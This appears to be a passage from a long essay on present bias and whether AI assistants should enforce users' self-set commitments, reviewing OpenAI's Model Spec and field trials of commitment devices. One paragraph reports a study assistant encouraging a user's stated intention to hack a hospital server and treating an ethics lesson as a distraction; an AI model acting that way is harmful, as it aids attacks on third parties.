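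Suppose the supplier wants to raise the contract's annual price by 8%, from $200,000 to $216,000. The agent points out that this is $6,000 over the limit and asks what has changed. If the CFO replies that the only rival supplier has withdrawn, an assumption has changed and the agent can release the renewal. If the CFO says that avoiding a disruptive switch is now worth the extra money, the CFO has made a new trade-off. If the CFO says only that it's late, nothing relevant has changed, and the renewal could wait until morning.

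But if the offer expires at midnight, waiting is the same as refusing. Schrage doesn't say what the agent should do then, so a working charter would need a rule for deadlines. In this case the agent should probably let the order stand and put it on the next day's agenda, because losing a supplier could easily cost more than $16,000.

An assistant could treat Alice's burger in the same way, by filling the basket and asking what has changed before it places the order. In the beta-delta model, nothing has changed except how soon dinner is. Still, Alice could sincerely reply that she now cares more about enjoyment than about health, since at that moment she does. The assistant would then have to ask whether she wants the rule changed for next week as well. She could also make up a reason. Schrage writes that "a revision that costs nothing to fake was never a commitment at all", but typing that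 she skipped lunch takes Alice almost no effort. The record would help a little, because the assistant could point out that she has reported skipping lunch on nine of the last ten Thursdays.

The paper is a proposal and reports no trial data. It predicts that, over the next decade, people who use agents to avoid deliberating will diverge from people who examine their own records. Schrage expects the first group to report rising satisfaction and productivity, and accepts that both gains will be real. That makes the theory hard to test, because the remaining evidence would be measures such as the deference rate, which Schrage says do not directly measure agency. It is also unclear what people who never argue with their agents have lost if they end up happier and get more done.

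Schrage also considers the objection that people who didn't want to track one self are unlikely to want to track several, and that constant deliberation could crowd out the unselfconscious activity that gives life much of its value. Schrage's reply is to use the system only for consequential decisions. Ordering one burger probably isn't consequential, but late-night orders might be if they continue for a year.

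A charter could also make it harder for its author to change. Schrage warns that an agent that holds its user to a snapshot of her preferences stops her from becoming anyone she hadn't already committed to being. The CFO's charter therefore says that the aim is not consistency with past decisions, and it authorises the CFO to reverse them. This is sensible, but it weakens the commitment, because if Alice can override her charter when her values have changed, she can also override it when she is hungry.

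### Which message current assistants follow

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, largely supports Schrage's claim about the default. It ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on the models, then instructions from users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants models to follow this chain of command because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

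Alice's two messages come from the same source, so the ranking doesn't decide between them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version's tie-break as favouring explicit instructions over implicit ones, then later ones over earlier ones. Both of her messages are explicit, so the later one, for the burger, wins. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision includes an updated chain of command. But Mowshowitz compared the two most recent versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", so the tie-break probably still applies.

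The new version does discuss second thoughts. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says a user might regret sending an angry email, or realise that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". It allows the model to raise such points and help the user reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This warns against guessing what a user will decide, whereas Alice had already decided on her rule and written it down. The passage supports reminding her of the rule before ordering, but it doesn't clearly support refusing to order.

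The October revision also covers what a model should remember. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says to, so ordering a burger shouldn't erase Alice's diet. Since later instructions also override earlier ones, she can have the burger tonight and return to her diet tomorrow, which is what a present-biased Alice would ask for every night. Actual behaviour may differ, since OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

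The chain of command does offer Alice a way to bind herself. A company that builds a diet app could instruct the model to refuse contrary orders whenever a user has locked a rule. Alice's order would then conflict with the developer's instruction, which outranks it, as well as with her own Sunday rule. Her rule would be stronger in that app than in a general chat assistant, but she would depend on the company to include a way to unlock it.

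Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action. A model that relied more on its own judgement might be better at seeing the purpose of Alice's diet. However, she might find it harder to predict whether the model would hold firm, which she needs to know when deciding how far to rely on it.

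### Trials of tools that hold people to their intentions

The closest evidence on assistants that enforce commitments comes from tools for managing screen time and study. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant that compares what people do on a computer with what they said they would do. The user types an intention, such as "study", and the assistant asks a couple of questions to make it more specific. A language model then checks the screen every two seconds, and if the user has strayed from the intention, the assistant shows a notification that they can dismiss.

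Twenty-two students and job seekers used three programs for a week each, in random order. One was the assistant, another repeated their intention every 25 minutes, and the third only logged their activity. People were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder, a difference of just under four minutes an hour. These figures come from the same scoring method that triggers the notifications, so people may partly have learned to avoid whatever triggered a notification. But participants rated their activity as slightly closer to their intentions with the assistant, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 4.23.

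But the assistant was also more disruptive, scoring 3.09 compared with 3.91 for the other two programs on a five-point scale where lower scores mean more disruption. Even so, people may prefer interruptions to being locked out. In earlier interviews with eleven computer users, Choi and colleagues found a strong preference for notifications over blocking. One interviewee had switched off a blocker to study English on YouTube and then got distracted.

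According to research reviewed in *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023), stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but they also frustrate people into giving them up. *SwitchTube* tested a very lenient alternative on 46 American YouTube users who wanted to change their habits. Participants spent one week using an app that opened with recommended videos ("Explore") and another week using one that opened with a search bar ("Focus"). In the third week, they could switch between the two whenever they liked.

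| | Explore | Focus | Free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with personal goals (median, out of 7) | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Satisfaction (median, out of 7) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes of use in the week (median) | 117 | 145 | 107 |

People used the switch a median of 8.5 times in the week. Many searched in Focus for a particular video and then turned the recommendations on. Lukoff and colleagues think this worked because people didn't see a page full of distractions when they opened the app.

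The advantage of free switching over Focus is uncertain. It was statistically significant for satisfaction but not for fit with goals, and the switching week always came last, when people were most used to the app. The low scores for Explore are weak evidence about YouTube itself, because the researchers made Explore more distracting by adding the word "viral" to every search. Still, the trial is some evidence that Alice could benefit from a diet setting she can turn off, if it keeps burgers off the screen when she opens the app to order lunch.

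*Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter scheme in an online web development course in India. Starting 37 days after it opened, the course let students in only during two-hour windows they had booked, though once inside they could stay as long as they liked. Over 25 days, 317 students turned up for 86.8% of 1,862 bookings, but watching about a minute of video counted as turning up, and they were active for at least half of the window in only 54.9%. Among the 180 students who studied both before and after the change, the average rose from 1.01 to 1.33 study days a week.

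This wasn't a randomised trial, and the students who booked were those who chose to carry on. Compared with an earlier course, the average effect across all 810 students who had taken both was about zero. Meenakshi V and colleagues attribute this to most of them having finished before the scheme began. They contrast their result with an experiment by Baker, Evans and Dee, in which 18,043 online learners took part and only inviting people to schedule their study did not improve persistence. Enforcement may explain the difference, but the courses and students differed too. In another experiment, Patterson found that a daily time limit that students set for themselves raised study time by 24% and completion by 40%.

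Students in the Indian course kept 88.8% of the bookings they made on the same day, 73.6% of those made a day ahead and 62.5% of those made two days ahead, though the last figure covers only 16 bookings. Either present bias or ordinary changes of circumstance would produce this pattern. Either way, Alice may find it easier to stick to a dinner she chooses at breakfast than to a menu she plans on Sunday for the whole week.

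### Setting the terms of Alice's rule

Students in the Indian course chose when to study, but the platform required everyone to book. If Alice's own authority is to justify refusing her, only she should be able to make a rule binding, and she should have to do so explicitly. Her doctor or partner could suggest a rule. Schrage makes a similar distinction for workplaces, where employees write their own charters and the employer may check only that a charter exists, that the employee really agreed to it and that departures from it are visible.

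The assistant also shouldn't enforce every rule it is given. When a user tells Choi and colleagues' assistant that he intends to hack into a hospital server, the assistant praises steps towards that goal and flags an ethics lesson as a distraction. Someone with an eating disorder could use a diet assistant to starve herself. Even an ordinary user may write too harsh a rule the morning after eating a burger, so a new rule could start a day later, once she has confirmed it on a normal afternoon. This delay would leave her without the rule's protection for at most one more day.

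How hard the rule should be to override depends on which exceptions the assistant is trying to allow. On an ordinary evening, Alice's burger still brings 2 units of pleasure and 3 units of later harm, and she gives the harm half weight. On a special evening, the burger brings 4 units of pleasure, and the planner approves of her eating it. The table shows what she does under different terms and what each outcome is worth by the long-run criterion.

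| To override the rule, Alice has to | Ordinary evening | Special evening |
|---|---|---|
| Just ask | Orders: −1 | Orders: +1 |
| (She can't override it) | Doesn't order: 0 | Doesn't order: 0 |
| Make an immediate effort worth 0.6 | Doesn't order: 0 | Orders: +0.4 |
| Pay a charge worth 1.2 next month | Doesn't order: 0 | Orders: −0.2 |
| Ask that morning | Doesn't order: 0 | Orders: +1 |

The effort and the charge deter her equally, because she counts the later charge at half. But if she orders anyway, the charge does her twice as much harm as the effort, so a small, immediate obstacle is better than a large bill later. Still, on an evening when the burger is worth 2.5 to her, she would make the effort to order it and end up worse off than if the assistant had said yes.

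Requiring notice avoids this waste. In the morning she is still impartial about dinner, so she asks for a burger only if it is worth having. But she can't always foresee a bad day at work. The assistant could accept requests without conditions until noon and ask for a small effort after that, such as explaining what has changed. A delay of several hours would amount to a refusal for a dinner she wants immediately, but would inconvenience her very little for a large withdrawal from her savings.

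Outright refusal is less strict than it looks, because Alice can open another app on her phone. If that takes an effort of 0.2, the refusal is an obstacle of only that size, which is too small to stop her on an ordinary evening. She may also stop using the assistant. Lukoff and colleagues describe a tool called HabitLab, whose users tended to start with demanding restrictions and gradually move to easier ones, while still hoping to return to the demanding ones. It therefore makes sense to start with a rule that she is likely to keep.

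An expiry date limits how long Alice's past self can bind her present self. If her values change for good at a random point during an eight-week rule, she spends an average of four weeks bound by a view she no longer holds. With a two-week rule, the average would be one week. But she would have to renew a shorter rule more often, and present-biased people tend to put off small chores, so renewal should take a single tap and happen when she isn't about to eat.

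She should also be able to cancel the rule at any time with a week's notice. Because of the delay, cancelling won't get her a burger right away, so present bias gives her no reason to do it. If her values have changed, she can cancel and have her burgers a week later. If she cancels in anger after a refusal, she has a week to change her mind.

Emergencies can't wait for a week's notice, or even for an explanation. Alice might feel faint, or be stranded somewhere with nothing else to eat. She could invent an emergency, but the assistant should usually believe her. If granting a false claim would do her 1 unit of harm and refusing a true one would do 50, it should grant any claim with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being true. It can keep a record of her claims so that she notices if she makes them regularly. If the rule protects her pension, granting a false claim could do as much harm as refusing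 a true one, and the claim would have to be more likely true than not. In that case, the assistant could release enough money for the next few days and ask someone she had named in advance about the rest.

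## How strong present bias is, and whether it is a mistake

The terms suggested for Alice's diet rule assume that she counts later harm at half its value, a figure that comes from a lecture example, not from data. If real people count later harm at nine-tenths of its value, the planner and the chooser will seldom disagree, and a strict rule will rarely be worth the trouble. The cause of a reversal also matters, because someone who miscalculated needs different help from someone who can't resist a burger.

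### Why money is a poor test

To test for present bias, researchers usually ask people to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later, and then ask again with both payments delayed equally. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) describes an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in which 82% of people preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30 weeks. When each payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, the figures were much closer, at 39% and 33%. The first result looks like strong present bias, but people may have liked the immediate $50 mainly because it was certain.

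The sums in that experiment were hypothetical, but trust also affects choices about real money. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) reviews studies in which researchers made later payments as reliable and as easy to collect as immediate ones. In those studies, the inconsistency almost disappeared on average.

Borrowing also makes it harder to infer present bias from choices about money, because people who can borrow and lend freely should just follow the market interest rate. In practice, they ask for much more. Ericson and Laibson report that representative samples in Denmark and Germany wanted returns of nearly 30% a year to wait, which is more than almost any credit card charges. It is hard to say what this measures, because people don't necessarily enjoy money on the day they receive it. Someone who takes $50 today may just leave it in the bank.

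### Measuring it with work

Augenblick and colleagues replaced money with tedious work, which people can't borrow or save and which is unpleasant at a known time. For seven weeks, 102 people at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and played short games of Tetris. In the first week, they divided tasks between weeks two and three, at several rates of exchange. In week two, when some of the work was due that day, they divided the tasks again. They had to carry out only one of these choices. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in week seven, so they were deciding only when to work.

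Participants in an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues gave themselves about 9% more work for week two when they chose a week ahead than when they chose on the day. In a companion experiment with cash, the researchers found virtually no present bias. In the version they published in 2015, they estimate beta at 0.89 for effort and 0.99 for money. They acknowledge that work isn't a perfect measure either, since people can rearrange the rest of their week around it.

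Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer pooled 28 studies that asked people to divide money or work between dates in this way. As Reddinger reports, they found no present bias over money and an average beta of 0.89 for effort. But journals may be more likely to publish studies that find an effect. After correcting for this, Imai and colleagues put beta for effort between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the method. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, whose meta-analysis includes studies that used other methods, put it at 0.82.

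Some effort experiments also ask people to predict their own later choices, which shows how far they foresee their present bias. The earlier ones always paid people after the work was over, so the researchers had to assume that beta was the same for money as for effort. A three-day online experiment published in 2026 avoided that assumption by paying everyone on day three, so the money was immediate for choices made that day and delayed for choices made on days one and two.

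Participants in that experiment took on 14% more transcription tasks for a later day than for the same day. Being paid on the day they chose, rather than later, changed the amount of work by only about 1%. Depending on the model, beta was between 0.70 and 0.79 for effort and between 0.93 and 1.09 for money, and only the effort figures differed reliably from 1. Participants predicted their choices as if their beta for effort were between 0.80 and 0.88. They therefore seem to have foreseen part of their present bias, though the gap between prediction and behaviour wasn't statistically significant. The analysis covers only 80 of the 138 people who started, partly because the researchers removed those whose choices were most erratic.

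In two earlier experiments, with a week between sessions instead of a day, participants foresaw none of their own present bias. In one of them, by Anastassia Fedyk, participants did expect other people to be present-biased and estimated those people's beta at 0.87. Alice's description of her own willpower may therefore be a poor guide for her assistant, especially when she is planning a week ahead.

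Reddinger suspects that experiments usually understate present bias because they ask people for many choices and carry out only one at random, so each choice is unlikely to count and the temptation is weaker. Reddinger had online workers divide 360 counting tasks between one Wednesday and the next, choosing once on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. Beta was 0.895 when each choice had a 10% chance of counting, and 0.281 when workers knew on the Wednesday that their choice would count. The second estimate is imprecise, but even 0.65, about the highest value that fits the data, is well below the usual estimates. Ordering dinner is more like the second case, because Alice knows that she will get the burger.

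The table shows what these estimates would mean for burgers that each do Alice 3 units of later harm. The planner objects to any burger that gives her less than 3 units of pleasure, while the chooser orders any that gives her more than 3 × beta.

| Beta | Source of the estimate | Burgers they disagree about | Most she can lose by ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Effort, highest corrected average | Pleasure of 2.97 to 3 | 0.03 |
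| 0.89 | Effort, uncorrected average | Pleasure of 2.67 to 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | Effort, three-day experiment | Pleasure of 2.10 to 3 | 0.90 |
| 0.28 | Effort, choice certain to count | Pleasure of 0.84 to 3 | 2.16 |

Alice's usual burger gives her 2 units of pleasure, so she would order it against her plan only in the last row. In the first two rows, an assistant that sided with the wrong self would do very little harm at any one meal.

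Counting digits is very different from being tempted by the smell of a burger, though, and present bias may be stronger for food. The switch to unhealthy snacks in Read and van Leeuwen's study was larger than we would expect if beta were near 1, although changes in hunger could explain some of it.

### Present focus without a divided self

A beta below 1 describes a pattern of choices that several mental processes can produce. Ericson and Laibson call preferences "present-focused" if people are more likely to choose something immediately enjoyable than they would be if all the consequences were delayed by the same amount. The beta-delta model is one model of such preferences.

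The models differ in whether a person's preferences are consistent over time and whether she wants to restrict her own later choices. One doesn't imply the other. A person who is partly aware of her present bias has inconsistent preferences and may want restrictions. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has consistent preferences but would still prefer a menu without the burger. Someone who takes rewards early because promised rewards sometimes don't arrive has consistent preferences and wants no restrictions.

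People who are naive or who misjudge time can also be inconsistent without wanting restrictions. Suppose that a delay feels as long as the square root of its length in days. Tomorrow feels 1 unit away, while days 100 and 101 feel 10 and 10.05 units away. A person who discounts felt time at a steady rate will mind waiting from today until tomorrow about twenty times as much as waiting from day 100 to day 101, so she can reverse her preferences just as a hyperbolic discounter does. Ericson and Laibson compare this to an optical illusion. Someone who learns that she misjudges time will try to correct for it, and has no reason to restrict her own choices.

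In a model by Xavier Gabaix and Laibson, people can't forecast future rewards precisely. They know this, so they adjust their forecasts towards what is typical, and an unusually good or bad consequence affects them less than it should. If Alice is like this, she may give her doctor's warning too little weight on Thursday because she can't picture what it means. An assistant could help her picture the consequences more clearly without taking either self's side.

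### The same pattern with no delay

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) present evidence that much of the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money comes from the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth. They asked 500 people how much money today would be worth the same to them as a delayed sum, such as $50 in twelve months. The same people also valued sums that would be paid immediately but shrunk several times first, such as $50 reduced by 4% twelve times. These second questions, which the paper calls atemporal mirrors, require similar reasoning but involve no waiting and have a right answer, in this case $50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64.

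People made the same kind of error in the mirrors as hyperbolic discounters seem to make about time. They valued sums too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many. To see how this produces a hyperbolic curve, suppose someone finds the calculation too hard and settles on a figure halfway between the right answer and $25.

| Times shrunk | Right answer | Her answer | Shrinkage per step implied by her answer |
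|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $36.50 | 27% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $27.82 | 4.8% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $13.31 | 1.6% |

The true rate is 4% throughout, but her answers don't change enough as the number of steps rises, so they make her look very impatient over one step and very patient over 84.

In the actual experiment, the yearly discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the mirrors, where nobody had to wait, it fell by 4.8 points for each extra twelve steps, which is 86% as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to the mirror answers, they got the correct delta of 0.96 but a beta of 0.85 instead of 1. An assistant that estimated Alice's beta from a questionnaire about money could easily mistake trouble with percentages for present bias.

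People who put a low value on a mirror also tended to put a low value on the matching delayed sum. The correlation was 0.34, which is high for this field but leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

Enke and colleagues also asked 645 other people how certain they were of each value they put on delayed money, and repeated some of the questions. People expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions, and gave a different answer to 60% of the repeated questions. When they expressed no doubt and gave the same answer twice, the fall in impatience over longer delays was only a tenth as strong as in the other decisions. Enke and colleagues therefore attribute at least 90% of the fall to errors.

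The link with doubt also appeared across decisions by the same person, so other differences between confident and doubtful people don't fully explain it. It appeared again when 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers. Enke and colleagues also made the questions harder, for instance by writing $40 as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" and allowing 25 seconds per question. People became less certain and less consistent, and their answers became more hyperbolic.

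Enke and colleagues found one exception to this pattern. When they moved both payments four to six months into the future, people became slightly more patient, and the implied yearly discount rate fell by about 4 points. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised the rate by about 4 points. The effect was no stronger among people who doubted their answers or when the questions were harder. Enke and colleagues conclude that the effect is genuine present bias, though much weaker than the curves suggest. In an earlier version of *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) note that present bias is substantially larger for primary rewards, such as food, than for money.

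Alice's conflict is more like this last test than the curves. Her two messages are about the same dinner, seen from Sunday and from Thursday, and the delay between its pleasure and its harm is the same both times. So complexity is a good reason not to infer present bias from how someone values money at different delays, but it doesn't explain a reversal like hers.

### Whether the pattern is an error

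Enke and colleagues think that policy should treat these patterns as errors to reduce, not as preferences to accommodate. This is hard to dispute in the mirrors, where someone who takes $28 today over $30.64 today has made a mistake by any standard. Even Infante and colleagues, who doubt that people have an inner rational agent, accept that overpaying for energy is a mistake.

With real delays, there is no right answer to check against, so the argument relies on the similarity between the two patterns. A critic could reply that people have hyperbolic tastes and are also bad at repeated multiplication. The link with doubt makes this less likely, because there is no obvious reason why someone with a firm taste for immediate money would be less sure of what she wants. But the delayed sums in the main comparison were hypothetical, and few people calculate compound discounts when deciding what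 to eat for dinner.

People's choices about money in the laboratory predict real behaviour, including saving and exercise, which is surprising if the pattern is mostly error. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023) suggests that people may use the same rough shortcuts in daily life as in the laboratory, or that their answers may contain some information about their true patience. If people do use the same shortcuts, clearer information could improve their decisions outside the laboratory too.

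### How an assistant could tell the difference

An assistant can correct a miscalculation without choosing between selves, because both selves would want the right figure. Suppose Alice asks it to withdraw $1,000 from an account that would earn 5% a year for twenty years. It could tell her that the money would grow to about $2,653. If she had guessed $1,500 and now wants to leave the money where it is, her mistake was in the calculation, and the assistant hasn't overruled her. If she understands the figure and still wants the $1,000, the assistant has to consider whether she is giving in to temptation, really needs the cash, or has a settled preference for spending now.

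It is harder to tell whether Alice's food choices are a mistake, because they don't depend on a single number she could get wrong, but she may overlook small harms spread over many days. Ericson and Laibson discuss a model by Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl in which people give too much weight to whichever difference between their options is largest. Tonight's pleasure then outweighs a slight loss of health on each of the next thousand days. When people consider a whole routine at once, the pleasure and the loss of health are both large, and they choose more patiently. The assistant could therefore show Alice a month of dinners instead of one. If that changes her mind, she may not need a rule that she can't override.

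If she is simply tempted, none of this will help much, and her standing instruction is more useful than another explanation. If she chooses a burger both in advance and on the night, and understands the consequences, she may just like burgers, and the assistant has nothing to correct.

The assistant could run a simple check based on the methods of Enke and colleagues by asking Alice the same question on two calm afternoons, along with how sure she is. If her answers vary or she has doubts, she probably finds the choice hard to evaluate, and better information is a sensible first step. If she firmly says salad every afternoon and burger every evening, difficulty evaluating the choice is unlikely to explain the switch.

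It would need to do this for each user, because people differ far more than the averages suggest. In the three-day experiment, about two-thirds of participants had a beta for effort below 1, and four had a beta below 0.1. Most of the remaining third were biased in the opposite direction and chose more work for the same day than for later days. The overall median was 0.91. For money, roughly equal numbers were biased toward the present and toward the future. These individual estimates are rough, since each rests on 45 answers over three days, but they are a reason not to build one average level of present bias into every assistant. If a user tends to work longer in the evening than she planned to, an assistant that served her planner would have to tell her to stop at the time she had planned.

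## Who asks to be bound, and whether binding helps them

If people identify with their planner, they should accept a commitment device when offered one, and benefit from it. Economists have tested both predictions in field experiments on saving, work, drinking and exercise. The results bear on how far an assistant should trust Alice's standing instruction, because she may be wrong about what will keep her to her plan.

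### Three trials that went well

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked up their savings. Clients picked a date or an amount and couldn't withdraw anything until they reached it. Of those offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average balances had risen by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group. Women whose answers to a questionnaire suggested present bias were more likely to sign up, as we would expect if some present-biased people know that they are.

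The average includes many inactive accounts. John (2018) points out in *When Commitment Fails* that half of the clients never made a second deposit. Only six of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it within the year.

Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, offered data entry workers in India an unusual contract. A worker could choose a daily output target. If she met it, she earned her usual piece rate, and if she missed it, she lost half her pay. Suppose she normally does 200 rupees' worth of work and sets a target of 160. She still earns 200 on a normal day, but if she does only 150 rupees' worth, she earns 75. The contract can only lower her pay for a given amount of work, so she has no reason to accept it unless she doubts her self-control.

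The experiment lasted a year and, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, involved 102 employees. Workers chose the penalty contract 36% of the time, and Kaur and colleagues found that using it raised output as much as an 18% increase in the piece rate would have. Workers met their targets 97% of the time, perhaps because they set cautious ones and stood to lose a lot. They also worked harder as payday approached, although the researchers had assigned paydays at random. The payday effect was strongly correlated with the contract's effect, so the contracts seem to have helped most the workers who found it hard to work for distant pay.

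Frank Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control*, also set in India, let people choose payments that depended on passing an alcohol test. John reports that 49% chose them when doing so was free and 32% when they had to give something up. Those who chose them passed the test 63% of the time, and heavy daytime drinking fell. Even those who failed may have drunk less than they otherwise would have. Paying to make one's income conditional on sobriety is unusually good evidence of wanting to be sober, because anyone who didn't want the pressure would do better with an unconditional payment.

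### A savings contract that most people broke

John ran a trial similar to the locked savings one, also in the Philippines, with 913 people who managed their household's budget. Nearly all of them were women, and most were poor. Marketers who worked for the research team but wore bank uniforms visited them at home, helped them draw up a savings plan for a coming expense such as school fees, and gave them an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. A random half were then offered the option of making the plan binding by committing to weekly or fortnightly instalments. Anyone who accepted and fell three instalments behind would pay a penalty to charity, which they had set themselves above a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos. A quarter were offered a locked account instead, and the rest were the control group.

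Of the people who heard the instalment offer, 27% accepted, compared with 42% for the locked account. By the date of their savings goal, about 130 days later on average, people offered the instalment account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, and people offered the locked account had saved 148 pesos more. On these averages alone, the instalment account looks like a success.

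But 63 of the 114 clients who took it up, or 55%, defaulted. They typically paid a penalty of between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage, and 31 of them lost everything they had put into the account. The other 51 clients completed their plans. John calculates that if finishing was worth more than 223 pesos to each of those 51, their gains outweighed all the penalties, but the clients who paid the penalties did not share in those gains.

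Clients who reported more emergencies defaulted more often, but emergencies were too rare and too evenly spread to explain most of the defaults. Clients reported them at a rate of about 2.8% a week, while 31% of clients stopped paying immediately after their opening deposit. When the bank invited clients to sign up for a second round, about two-thirds of those who had finished did so, compared with 29% of those who had defaulted. This suggests that many defaulters had come to see the contract as a mistake.

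John attributes the defaults to clients choosing penalties too small to hold them to their commitments. Four in five picked the lowest penalty allowed. To estimate how well people knew themselves, John asked them how they would ideally divide ten restaurant vouchers between two years, and how many they would be tempted to use in the first year. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were the most likely to sign up and then default. Those who reported more temptation tended not to sign up, and chose higher penalties if they did.

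This evidence is suggestive but limited. The test for present bias used choices about money, which measure it poorly, and it classed only 22% of defaulters as present-biased, compared with 17% of the whole sample. Family conflict probably also contributed to the defaults, since women with less say over the household budget defaulted more often.

### Why partial awareness can be worse than none

In John's model, a person who knows something about her present bias can do worse than one who knows nothing about it. Suppose she earns 1,000 pesos a month for two months and wants to buy something that costs 1,500 and is worth 1,600 to her. She has to save 500 in the first month. Each month there is a 30% chance that she loses her income.

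If she saves 500 and her second month's pay arrives, she can make the purchase and ends up 600 better off that month than if she had only her pay to spend. If the pay doesn't arrive, she still has the 500. The expected benefit of saving is therefore 0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 500 = 570, which is more than the 500 it costs, so the planner favours saving. With a beta of 0.5, the chooser values the 570 at 285, which is less than 500, and spends the money.

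A penalty of 500 − 285 = 215 would be just enough to make her save. But she would also have to pay it if she lost her first month's income, which would cost her 0.3 × 215 = 64.5 on average. She would gain only 0.7 × (570 − 500) = 49 on average by saving, so if she understands herself, she turns the contract down. The table compares her with people who have other betas or other beliefs.

| True beta | Beta she expects | Penalty she thinks she needs | What she does | Average result in pesos |
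|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 101 | Signs, and saves unless she loses her income | +19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 215 | Declines | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 101 | Signs, never saves and always pays | −101 |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | Declines, and doesn't save | 0 |

The fully naive person in the last row avoids the penalty because she thinks she can save without help. The partly naive person above her knows she has a problem but underestimates it. If she signs, even slight overconfidence leads her to default, because each person in the model picks the smallest penalty she thinks will work.

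Raising the minimum penalty to 150 would leave her worse off, because she would still sign and would lose 150 instead of 101. If the minimum were above about 163, she would decline, but so would the woman in the first row, whom the contract helps.

The harm depends on the penalty being all or nothing. A charge for each cigarette would make a partly naive smoker smoke somewhat less, even if it was too low to make her quit. A lock with no penalty seems safer still, but it can't make anyone save. In John's trial, 79% of the people with locked accounts made no further deposits, and those who had chosen a target amount couldn't get their opening deposit back until they reached the target.

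### Why so few people ask

If many people are present-biased and commitment can help them, we would expect a large market for commitment contracts. David Laibson's 2015 article "Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?" drew attention to the absence of such a market. Even when researchers offer people these contracts in trials, most decline. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a list of 14 studies of contracts with penalties, in which take-up ranged from 11% to 73% and averaged 22%.

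Some people may decline commitment because they are naive about their present bias, as in the last row of the table. Others may understand their bias but want to be free to abandon a plan if their circumstances change. The woman in the second row knows exactly how present-biased she is, and she declines because she may lose her income and need to drop the plan. If her income were guaranteed, a penalty of 200 would make her save, so she would never have to pay it and would gain 100. And if beta for most people is nearer 0.9 than 0.5, as many of the experiments with work suggest, they may not gain enough from commitment to want it.

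We therefore can't tell from a low take-up rate whether people are making a mistake, and a high rate can also mislead. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts to go to the gym more and contracts to go less. Some took up both. It is hard to think of a plan that both would serve, so these people may not have thought much about the offer or may have felt some pressure to say yes. DiTraglia and colleagues add that people in the gym study were too optimistic about how often they would go, and that measured present bias had little to do with who signed. They also cite a study by Sadoff and colleagues in which the people whose choices were most inconsistent over time were the least likely to want commitment.

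### Mandates against choice

Most trials can't show whether the people who declined would have benefited. DiTraglia and colleagues designed one that could, with about 4,500 clients at six branches of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City. In a standard pawn loan, a client hands over gold, borrows about 70% of its value and has three months to repay, with no schedule of payments. If she doesn't repay in time, she loses the gold and anything she has already paid. Clients put their chance of getting their gold back at 92% on average, but 44% of the loans ended in default.

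The researchers assigned clients at random to the standard loan, to a structured loan with three monthly instalments, or to a choice between the two. The structured loan charged a late fee of 2% of the instalment. Requiring the structured loan cut defaults by 7.7 percentage points, or 17.5%, and borrowers' costs by 19%. But only 11% of the clients who were given a choice took it.

DiTraglia and colleagues measured the effect on the other 89% by comparing borrowers who had to take the structured loan with borrowers who could choose. The 11% who like structure have it in both groups, so any difference in average costs comes from the people who would decline it. Dividing that difference by 0.89 gives their average saving, which was 192 pesos, or 6.8% of the loan. They found no evidence that people who chose structure saved more than people who didn't, though so few chose it that the comparison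 can't be precise. When they estimated the effect separately for borrowers with different characteristics, structure appeared to raise costs for only about 1%.

Borrowers who paid less weren't necessarily better off, since they may have valued the flexibility of the standard loan. But impatience alone would explain preferring that loan only if a borrower's discount rate were over 1,000%, and allowing for travel costs and sentimental attachment to the gold didn't change the conclusion. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect that borrowers refused a tool for preventing default because they didn't expect to default. The researchers can't confirm this, since their measures of overconfidence and present bias didn't predict who chose structure.

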